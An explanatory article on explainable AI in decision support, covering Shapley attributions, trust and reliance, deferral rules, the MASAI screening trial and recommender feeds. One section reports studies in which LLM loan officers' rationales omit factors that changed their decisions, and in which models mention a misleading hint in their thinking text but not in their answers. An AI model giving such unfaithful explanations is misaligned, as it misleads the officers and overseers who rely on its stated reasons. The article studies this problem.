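# Explainable AI in Decision Support: Human Control, Trust, Cognitive Load and Decision Speed

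## What is an AI explanation, and what does calibrated trust mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's output, or other information about it. Much of the research concerns decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person makes or can change. Recommender systems, which select and rank films, products or posts for a particular user, are closely related. Designers add explanations hoping that people will trust a system when it deserves trust, and decide faster and with less effort.

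Suppose a bank's loan officer must decide whether to approve a loan. A model trained on past loans predicts a 30% risk that the applicant will default, and the software recommends refusal because the bank's guideline is to refuse anyone above 25%. The officer has read the application and perhaps met the applicant, and she may know something the model has no input field for, such as a new job that starts next month. But the prediction draws on far more past loans than she could remember. If her screen shows only the prediction and the recommendation, she has AI-only support. An explanation is whatever the bank adds to that screen to help her decide whether to follow the recommendation in this case.

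### Why people wanted explanations

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied if-then rules that programmers had worked out with specialists. A user who doubted a conclusion could in principle ask for the rules behind it, though a long list of rules may not have made it clearer. A modern credit model built with machine learning may combine hundreds of small decision trees, all fitted to data by an algorithm, so the user has no human-written rules to ask for. Lenders accept this because such models predict better than simpler ones that a person can read. But *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit scoring, points out that lenders also need a defensible account of each score. They usually fit whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards.

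In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date the field's consolidation to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme that funded after-the-fact explanation techniques. In the same year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which made explanation a matter of legal compliance. Their account is hostile, since they want research to move on from such explanations altogether. They also note that the DARPA programme made users' trust its central objective. Taken literally, this is an odd aim, because an officer who puts more trust in a bad model makes worse decisions.

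### What the user sees

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts explanations by the question a user might ask a model: why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, how it works in general, what would have to change for a different output, and what similar cases look like. The table below extends this classification to the forms of explanation a loan officer might see, with invented entries for the refused applicant.

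| Kind of explanation | What the officer might see | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Debt: +17.5 points. Income: −7.5 points. | How much did each input push the prediction up or down? |
| Heat map | A scanned bank statement with some areas shaded, or a letter with some words highlighted | Which parts of the image or text counted? |
| Similar examples | Ten past applicants with much the same figures, three of whom defaulted | What happened in comparable cases? |
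| Counterfactual explanation | With monthly debt payments of €400 instead of €650, the recommendation would be approval. | What change would have altered the output? |
| Rule | When debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant missed a payment this year, the recommendation is refusal, whatever the other entries. | What was enough to settle the output? |
| Confidence score | Recommendations like this one turn out right about 8 times in 10. | How likely is the advice to be right? |
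| Written rationale | The applicant has a steady income, but his existing debts leave little room for another repayment. | Why, in ordinary words? |

Such rules are often called anchors. Haag treats them as the logical opposite of counterfactuals, because an anchor specifies which changes would leave the prediction unchanged. A confidence score gives no reason for a recommendation, but it bears directly on what the officer needs to know. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes in its survey of earlier work that a simple confidence indicator may help people adjust how much they rely on a model. This can work only if the scores are sound, meaning that about 80% of the recommendations scored at 80% are right.

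Most of the entries in the table are local explanations, which concern one applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, for example by ranking the inputs that matter most overall. Explanations also differ in where they come from. A short list of rules or a simple weighted sum needs no separate explanation, since the officer can read the model itself. A post-hoc method probes a finished model from outside. LIME, one of the best-known post-hoc methods, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, then shows the user the simple model.

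Afroogh and colleagues see a dilemma in using a simple model to explain a complex one. If the two matched exactly, the bank could discard the complex model, but if they don't, the explanation is wrong somewhere, and perhaps nobody knows where. This seems too strong as a judgment of usefulness, because a road map leaves out most details of the road and still helps people find their way. The warning about unknown errors still holds, and it applies to the most popular method in credit risk.

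### A Shapley attribution worked by hand

The attribution in the table comes from a calculation short enough to do on paper. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies the same idea to predictions by dividing the change in predicted risk among the input features.

Suppose the model uses only income and debt. With neither known, it predicts a default risk of 20%, the average for all applicants. The prediction is 15% with income only, 40% with debt only, and 30% with both. Together the two features raise the prediction by 10 percentage points, and the task is to split those points between them.

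The difficulty is that a feature's contribution depends on what the model already has.

- If income comes first, it moves the prediction from 20% to 15%, a change of −5. Debt then moves it from 15% to 30%, a change of +15.
- If debt comes first, it moves the prediction from 20% to 40%, a change of +20. Income then moves it from 40% to 30%, a change of −10.

Shapley's answer is to average over the possible orders:

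income: (−5 − 10) / 2 = −7.5 points

debt: (15 + 20) / 2 = +17.5 points

The two contributions add up to the 10-point rise, as they must. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so practical software uses shortcuts.

Even in this small example, the result is easy to misread. Income lowers the risk by 5 points in one order and by 10 in the other, so −7.5 matches neither, and the officer cannot see from it that income matters more for applicants with debts. If the debt were not known, the prediction would fall by 15 points, from 30% to 15%, rather than by the 17.5 points attributed to the debt. Treating an input as "not known" also involves a choice, because a model normally needs a value for every input. The software has to fill the gap, typically with values from other applicants, and different ways of filling it produce different attributions. Finally, the attributions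 describe only the model, so they cannot show whether paying off the debt would make this man less likely to default.

### Does a written rationale reflect what drove the answer?

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* observes that neither loan officers nor applicants read attributions presented as a column of signed numbers. Designers have therefore begun to use a large language model (LLM) to turn the attributions into a paragraph. In other systems, the LLM judges the application itself and gives its own reasons. In both cases, the officer gets fluent prose but cannot easily tell whether it is true.

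Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) stresses that this differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation sounds to a person. Suppose a model bases its output on an applicant's postcode, but its rationale cites his debts. The loan officer confirms that the debt figures are correct and signs off, without having checked the factor that produced the output. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* argues that fluency makes an ungrounded credit rationale dangerous, because such a rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one.

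An LLM's explanation of another model's score depends heavily on the information the bank gives it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compared the features that LLMs ranked as important with reference rankings from two ordinary credit models. When the LLMs had no access to the reference attributions, their rankings only partly matched the reference rankings. This is probably because an LLM without that information relies on general knowledge about lending, so it picks factors that matter to lenders in general but may not have mattered to the model it is explaining.

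LLMs that make the prediction themselves have the same problem. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, 2025) had LLMs predict loan defaults and found that their explanations of their own predictions often failed to match SHAP attributions. SHAP is itself an approximation, so a mismatch does not prove which of the two is wrong. A more direct test is to change the input and see how the decision responds.

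In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and tested whether the models' written reasoning left out factors that influenced their decisions. For each suspected factor, such as religion or writing style, another LLM produced two versions of an application, one with more of the factor and one with less. The researchers counted a factor as an unstated influence if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the written reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision differed between versions.

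Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants of a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern in the written reasoning for the refusal, while good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the reasoning for the approval. An officer who read either text alone would have seen nothing wrong. Five of the seven models showed a similarly unstated preference for women, and three favoured applicants with better English.

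These effects are small, the applications were artificial, and all seven models date from 2025. The rewriting may also have changed more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for this reason. Arcuschin and colleagues add that an unstated factor is not necessarily improper. Still, the study establishes that a rationale can be coherent and cite only respectable financial reasons, yet leave out something that changed the outcome.

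Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, come to a friendlier conclusion by a different route. If an explanation is faithful, they reason, it should help an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different case. They showed observers a model's answer to one question, say whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two features. The observers predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

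(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

As a hypothetical example, if observers predict correctly 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with it, the explanation provides 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the measured figure ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that self-explanations carry some information an outsider lacks. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were LLMs, so the results provide little evidence of how much a loan officer would learn.

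The two studies are compatible because an explanation can convey the main factors in a decision, which help an observer predict the next one, and still omit a factor that changes the outcome of three or four applications in a hundred. The main factors may be enough for everyday use, but they are not enough for discrimination law or for an applicant whose outcome the omitted factor changed.

Many current LLMs generate a long "thinking" text before the visible answer, and the answer can omit influences that the thinking text mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint in the question had influenced the answer of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). In 55.4% of these cases, only the thinking text mentioned the hint. Both texts mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A person who sees only the answer, as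 most users do, would have learned of the hint about a third of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged hints in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers.

No one can yet give a faithfulness score for a model that doesn't depend on the method used to measure it. In *Lie to Me*, overall faithfulness was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing tests are poorly suited to self-explanations, partly because the same model can produce different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which do publish some results, evaluate and report them differently.

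Counterfactual explanations are easier to check than rationales, since anyone with access to the model can make the suggested change and see whether the decision flips. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models passed this test more often. Prompting the models with rationales made their edits smaller and closer to what people would cite, but less faithful. The officer can test written rationales the same way. If the rationale is that debt was decisive, she can lower the debt figure and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

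### Trust is a belief and reliance is an action

The value of even a faithful explanation depends on what the officer does with it. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though ordinary speech often doesn't. Trust is a person's belief that the system will perform well, and studies usually measure it by questionnaire. Some definitions stress risk. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is how the person acts on the advice, whether by following it, shifting her own judgement towards it or rejecting it.

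*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser. A customer who distrusts the adviser may still decide that taking the advice is the best option available, while one who generally trusts him may decide that he is wrong this time. Trust and reliance tend to rise together, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire ratings of how far they would rely on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A bank that surveys its loan officers and finds that they trust a model therefore learns rather little about how often they follow its recommendations.

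Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and in each individual case. If the model is right on 80 applications in 100 and the officer believes it is right on about 80, her trust is calibrated overall. If she believes it is right on 95, she trusts it too much.

However, overall calibration does not show the officer which 20 recommendations are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. If the errors are purely random, she should always follow the model if it does better than she does on average, and never follow it if it does worse. Judging each case separately helps only when the errors have a pattern, for example when the model misjudges people who have just become self-employed. An explanation could help her spot such a pattern. This is what it means to say that explanations calibrate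 trust, and a questionnaire about trust in general cannot test whether they do.

### Two rates, and a hundred loan applications

Schemmer and colleagues measure case-by-case judgement by having each participant decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. They compute two rates from the cases where the person and the AI at first disagree.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt after a wrong first answer. Where they fail to adopt it, they underrely.
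- Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people keep against wrong advice. Where they give way, they overrely.

Both rates exclude cases where the officer's initial decision matches the model's recommendation, because when both are "refuse", nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment.

In a hypothetical set of 100 loan applications, the officer's first answer and the model's advice are both right in 60. Only the model is right in 20, only the officer is right in 10, and both are wrong in 10. Assume that the officer never changes her answer when the model agrees with it.

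| First answer and advice | Cases | Final decisions right, without explanations | Final decisions right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 79 |

With explanations, the officer adopts more of the model's good advice, as her relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 80%. But she also rejects its bad advice half as often, as her relative self-reliance falls from 60% to 30%. Her accuracy rises by one percentage point, which a bank that tracked accuracy alone would report as a small success. If the errors she used to catch were the expensive ones, such as approving loans to people who then default, the bank has lost money on the change.

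The table also shows that neither version achieves synergy, meaning that the person and AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone. The officer alone gets 70 decisions right and the model alone gets 80, while together they get 78 without explanations and 79 with them. According to Schemmer and colleagues, synergy requires the person to successfully resist wrong advice more often than she rejects right advice. Without explanations, she successfully resists wrong advice 6 times and rejects right advice 8 times. With explanations, the counts are 3 and 4. Had she accepted the right advice in 16 of the 20 cases and still resisted the wrong advice in 6 of the 10, the total would have been 82.

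Studies also measure reliance in other ways. Some report how often people end up agreeing with the AI, which rises from 86 cases to 93 in the illustration but does not show whether they were right to agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the two rates, while another ten judged reliance by the final decision alone. The second approach counts the ten applications where the officer and the model are both wrong as overreliance, even though the model did not change her mind. Overreliance without explanations is then 14 cases out of 20, or 70%. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, it is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The officer's behavior is the same in both calculations, so readers need to know which cases an overreliance percentage is based on.

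Real experiments do not all follow the pattern of the illustration. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, using AI advice shown either alone or with the influential words highlighted. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which is well within chance. Average trust was practically the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour. However, participants who trusted the AI more adopted more of its good advice and resisted less of its bad advice.

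The study's design limits what can be concluded from this. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and people do barely better than chance at this task. Deciding alone first may also have anchored participants to their own answers, which would explain why they rejected so much correct advice.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off closer to the one in the table. Participants whose explanations included similar examples adopted correct advice more often than those who saw only feature-based explanations, but resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people follow the AI more, and this increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Across the 27 articles Haag pooled, adding explanations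 to AI support improved accuracy slightly on average.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is one possible reason people follow wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis list it, together with complacency, among the causes of overreliance, and contrast it with algorithm aversion, which leads people to dismiss advice because it comes from a machine. Automation bias is a habit, whereas overreliance is an outcome that can occur without it. An officer who works through every figure and still finds a faulty recommendation convincing has overrelied without any automation bias. A colleague who accepts every recommendation unread shows automation bias even in a week when the model makes no mistakes. On the hundred applications above, that colleague would get 80 right, more than the careful officer does with or without explanations, so a bank that looked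 only at accuracy would take him for the better judge.

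## How can a decision system keep a person in control?

A bank that cared only about accuracy might let the model decide every application. If the bank wants an officer to stay in control, it can change more than the model's explanations. It also chooses which applications reach her, whether she sees the model's advice before or after forming a view, and what happens to an application if she does nothing.

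### Who sees what, and who can stop the decision

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale of how much control a system leaves to a person. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers all the options, a short list or a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9, it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10, it decides and acts without any human involvement.

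The table follows one loan application through six arrangements and places each on the scale.

| Arrangement | What happens, in order | Who can stop the decision | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The officer opens the file and sees the recommendation with it. She then decides. | The officer | 4 |
| Advice after her own judgment | She reads the file and records an answer. The recommendation then appears, and she keeps or changes her answer. | The officer | 4 |
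| Approval before action | The software prepares a refusal. She reads it and approves or rejects it. | The officer, by withholding approval | 5 |
| Monitoring with a veto | The software lists a refusal that will go out at five o'clock. She can cancel it before then. | The officer, if she acts in time | 6 |
| Machine decision with deferral | The software decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to her. | The officer for the cases passed to her, nobody for the others | 7 or above for cases the machine keeps, 1 to 4 for the rest |
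| Full automation with appeal | The software decides and notifies the applicant, who can ask for a person to look again. | Nobody beforehand, though a reviewer can reverse it | 7 or above until someone appeals |

The first three arrangements all count as human-in-the-loop, because a person must act before the decision takes effect. Under a veto, the officer can stop any refusal, but it takes effect if she does nothing. If 300 applications come in on a busy day and she has time for 60, a system that needs her approval leaves 240 applicants waiting, while a veto system sends out 240 decisions that nobody has looked at. The bank may prefer the faster system, but it can hardly claim that she controlled those decisions.

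The scale measures only how much the machine does, so it gives advice the same level whether the officer sees it before or after making their own judgment. But an officer who has already written "approve" can compare the recommendation with that judgment, and researchers have tested in experiments whether the order changes what people do.

Parasuraman and his co-authors applied the scale separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Loan software may fetch an applicant's credit record and calculate the risk of default with no human help, yet leave the lending decision to an officer, a difference that a single level for the whole system would not show.

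Explanations also serve a different purpose in each arrangement. When advice comes first, the explanation that comes with it may affect how the officer reads the rest of the file. When advice comes second, she needs an explanation mainly where the advice differs from her own judgement, and she already has reasons to weigh against the explanation. When she must approve a decision before the system acts, the explanation is in effect an argument for approval, so she also needs to see the reasons against the decision. An officer with a veto over hundreds of decisions can't read an explanation of each, so an alert that flagged the twenty most unusual cases would probably give her more control.

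A deferral system can work without any explanation, though a short reason for passing a case on, such as a missing payslip, would help the officer know where to start. It is less clear whether she should also see the model's guess. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) sets out a scheme in which the person makes her own decision on every case the model passes to her. If the bank shows her the guess anyway, she again receives advice before deciding, and does so on the cases where the model is least confident.

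Under full automation, the applicant needs the explanation most, because he has to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. A counterfactual explanation may help him more than a list of attributions. Appeals can correct wrongful refusals but not loans the bank should have refused, since applicants have no reason to appeal an approval. Recommender systems also depend on correction after the event, since a feed ranks posts without users' prior approval and they can then adjust it only through the controls it offers.

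### When should the machine pass a case on?

A system that defers some cases to a person needs a rule for choosing them, and a simple rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the machine's decision is right (not the applicant's default risk), C the cost of an error, r the cost of having a person review the case, and h the share of cases the person gets wrong.

If the machine decides, the expected cost is (1 − p)C.

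If the person decides, the expected cost is r + hC, because the bank always pays r for her time and loses C if she makes a mistake, which happens with probability h.

The machine should therefore defer when

(1 − p)C > r + hC

Dividing by C and rearranging gives a threshold for the machine's confidence:

p < 1 − h − r/C

With C = 100, r = 2 and h = 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93, so cases below 93% confidence go to the officer. An application at 90% confidence has an expected cost of 10 if the machine decides it and 7 if the officer does. At 97%, the machine's expected cost is 3 and the officer's is still 7.

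Raising the cost of an error from 100 to 1,000 lifts the threshold only to 94.8%, and no error cost could push it above 95%, because the officer also makes mistakes. A more expensive or less accurate reviewer lowers the threshold. With the error cost at 100, it falls to 75% at r = 20, and to 78% at h = 0.20 with r back at 2. The formula also treats all errors alike, so a bank that loses more from a default than from turning away a good customer would have to give each kind of error its own cost.

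*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970, in which deferring has a fixed cost c and the machine answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. In the loan example, c is 7/100. Recent work often splits that cost, as above. For example, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses one cost for the expert's errors and another for consulting the expert.

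### How the rule goes wrong

The calculation uses the true probability that the machine is right, but the software has only its own confidence score. Suppose the model reports 95% confidence on applicants who have just become self-employed but is right on only 80% of them. The machine then decides these applications itself at an expected cost of 20 each, when the officer could have handled them for 7. Over a hundred applications the bank loses an extra 1,300, and it may not find out, since nobody opens the files. Better explanations wouldn't help, because nobody would read them. To find the errors, the bank would have to send the officer a random sample of the cases the machine decided.

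Scores that are too low do less damage here. If the model's score is 90% but it is right 97% of the time, the bank spends 7 on a case that would have cost it 3, and the officer loses some time.

The other weak point is h, the officer's error rate. An officer who gets 5% of all applications wrong may get more than 5% of the deferred ones wrong, because the machine defers the cases where its confidence is low, and these may be hard for her too. Suppose the machine is 80% confident about a group of applications, and is right about 80% of them, while the officer gets 30% of them wrong. Letting the machine decide would cost 20 per application. The rule puts the cost of deferring at 2 + 5 = 7, but the real cost is 2 + 30 = 32.

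Madras and colleagues give a medical example. A model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the kind without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this kind, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should pass cases on even when its confidence is fairly high. They add that a doctor who is more biased than the model against some group of patients should receive fewer of that group's cases.

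Replacing the average h with the person's error rate on cases like this one fixes the problem in both directions. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when human review has no downside and all errors are equally serious, the best policy is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the machine to be right on the case. It is difficult to estimate how likely the person is to be right on a given case.

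### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the model from the start to take the person into account. The model can answer a case or pass it to the person. Training counts the model's error on the cases it answers and the person's error on the cases it passes, so the model learns to pass the cases where the person tends to do better. If the person were equally reliable on every case, the method would reduce to a fixed penalty for passing, as in Chow's rule.

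One of their tests used COMPAS data to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers made the simulated decision-maker unreliable by flipping 30% of its predictions for defendants below the average age. Compared with models trained with a fixed penalty, the deferring models sent the decision-maker more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best combinations of model and decision-maker outperformed either one alone.

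That result needs some caution because the "decision-maker" was a second neural network, and the extra information the researchers gave it was whether the defendant later reoffended violently. That information is part of the answer, and no judge has it when deciding on bail. The experiment shows that the method can find a partner's strengths when they are large and stable, but not that real judges or loan officers have such strengths.

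Mozannar and Sontag explain why the model and the deferral rule should be trained together rather than one after the other. In a lending version of their example, most applicants are salaried, and the loan officer never misjudges them. The model is too simple to learn the patterns for both salaried and self-employed applicants, so if it is trained alone, it fits a compromise that does badly on both groups. When the officer's record is included in training, the model can leave the salaried applicants to her and fit only the patterns for the self-employed.

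One method lets a model hand cases to a person by adding "ask the person" to its list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct label, and also for asking if the person got that case right. A second method separately estimates the model's and the person's chances of being right, then gives each case to whichever has the higher chance. On a photograph-sorting task with only 2,000 training examples, the first method reached 70.1% accuracy and the second 62.3%.

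In another version of the task, the researchers simulated an average person from labels that crowdworkers had given to the pictures. Joint training got 96.3% right and the separate method 95.1%, but joint training also sent the person 48% of the pictures instead of 21%. For every 100 pictures, it avoided 1.2 errors and needed about 28 more reviews. Whether the added accuracy is worth the extra reviews depends on their price. If an error cost the bank 100 (C) and a review cost 2 (r), joint training would save it 120 and the extra reviews would cost 56. At 5 per review, they would cost about 140, which is more than the bank would save.

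Dividing the work between a person and a classifier can also make decisions less fair than either would make alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested the separate method on screening tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other tweets, while the gap for the simulated human expert was 3 points. When the two shared the work, the gap was 44.9 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

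All these methods need a record of what people decided on cases with a known outcome. A bank has such a record for the loans it made, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The available reviewers also change over time, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses.

### The MASAI trial: one radiologist or two

In many European breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no sign of cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a large test of allocation in this kind of routine care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or to screening in which an AI risk score determined how many radiologists read each scan (Hernström, Josefsson and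 colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

In the AI group, screening worked like this:

1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with settings meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score.
2. Scans with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Scans with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the outset. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading.
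4. The radiologist recalled the woman for further tests, cleared her, or referred a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

A single reading combined two of the arrangements in the table, because the score was advice that came first and the marks were advice that came second. The software never cleared a woman by itself. It did remove the second reader by itself, but a radiologist who felt unsure could bring colleagues back in through the meeting.

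The trial's final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines these results with the earlier figures on detection and workload.

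| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms, a strong result for a randomised trial of this size. The interval-cancer result is weaker than some of the publicity suggests. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers, which is what the counts show, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was their aim, but did not show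 that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was higher in the AI group (338 of 420) than in the other group (262 of 355). Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 fewer that surfaced later. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Many may be cancers that the next screening round would have found at a later stage, and finding these earlier is the hoped-for benefit, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade form of early, non-invasive cancer in the AI group, which offers some reassurance.

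The workload figure measures the number of readings, not the time they took. A reading with marks to check may take longer than one without, and most of the readings saved were second readings of low-risk scans, which may have been quick. The figure also excludes the price of the software. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the economic analysis was still under way when the final results came out. The trial also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

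The marks are the closest thing in MASAI to an explanation, since they work much like a heat map. The trial compared the whole package with no AI at all, so it cannot show how much the marks contributed. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, or because they looked harder at scans with a high score, as Hernström and colleagues intended them to. The number of readings fell because 93% of scans went to a single reader, and it would have fallen even if the software had shown the radiologists nothing.

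Some evidence also suggests that the radiologists used their authority. They were told to recall every woman whose scan was in the highest-risk group, about 1% of scans, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them would have sharply increased the number of false alarms.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, divided the same work differently by having two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a scan with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore make people look again, but it could not influence their first reading with a score, a mark or a reason. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the same trial one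 radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The review advises against averaging this trial's results with MASAI's because the two trials were designed to answer different questions.

A proposal from Norway goes further than MASAI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes the proposal, which is to let the AI read first and send only high-risk scans to radiologists. The Norwegian study, based on 30,724 past examinations, estimated that this would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Replacing two readers with one can save at most half the readings, so a cut of 70% means that many scans would have no human reader. The missed cancers would be among those scans, where no radiologist would see any marks the AI made.

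## How do recommender systems explain themselves and take correction from users?

On a video platform, software makes the first selection, as it would in the Norwegian screening proposal. It picks perhaps twenty videos out of millions, and the viewer never sees the rest. A bad pick wastes only a few minutes of her time, so nobody would pay a person to check the list first. Her control depends on whether she can tell why a video was recommended and change what is recommended next.

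### How a feed ranks videos, and where a viewer can step in

Most large recommenders learn from past behaviour. A common method, matrix factorisation, gives every viewer and every video a short list of numbers. Multiplying each of the viewer's numbers by the video's matching number and adding the results gives a predicted rating. An algorithm chooses the numbers to fit millions of past ratings, so none of them has a label such as "likes comedy", and the system has no ready-made explanation to show users.

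A feed often combines several predictions. Suppose a platform predicts how likely a viewer is to open a video and how likely she is to finish it once opened. It gives the first prediction a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1. For a political debate the chances are 40% and 20%, and for a cello lesson they are 20% and 50%.

debate: 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.20 = 1.4

cello lesson: 3 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.50 = 1.1

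The debate goes on top. A viewer who would rather have the lesson could step in at four places:

- Her profile. If she deletes old debates from her watch history and the predicted chance of a click falls to 25%, the debate's score drops to 0.95.
- The ranking weights. With equal weights the lesson wins by 0.7 to 0.6, though the predictions about her are unchanged.
- The individual item. A "not interested" button removes this debate and may lower the score of similar videos.
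- The algorithm. She could switch to a list of the newest videos from channels she follows, which uses neither prediction.

Few platforms offer all four, and users need some idea of how the ranking works to choose among them. Kunkel's doctoral thesis, *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations* (2022), describes a study in which 170 people sorted cards to show how they thought a recommender they used produced its suggestions. One group of 79 laid out a sequence of steps, from collecting data to presenting results, and 66 grouped the cards by theme. The remaining 25, whose cards showed no discernible pattern, tended to describe the system in human terms and trusted it more than the other groups did.

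Kunkel concludes that designers could use vivid, metaphorical language to instil trust. If the goal is calibrated trust, this looks like bad advice, because the people with the most confused picture already had the most trust. But the study is a survey, so it cannot show that the confusion caused the trust.

### Seven aims that can conflict

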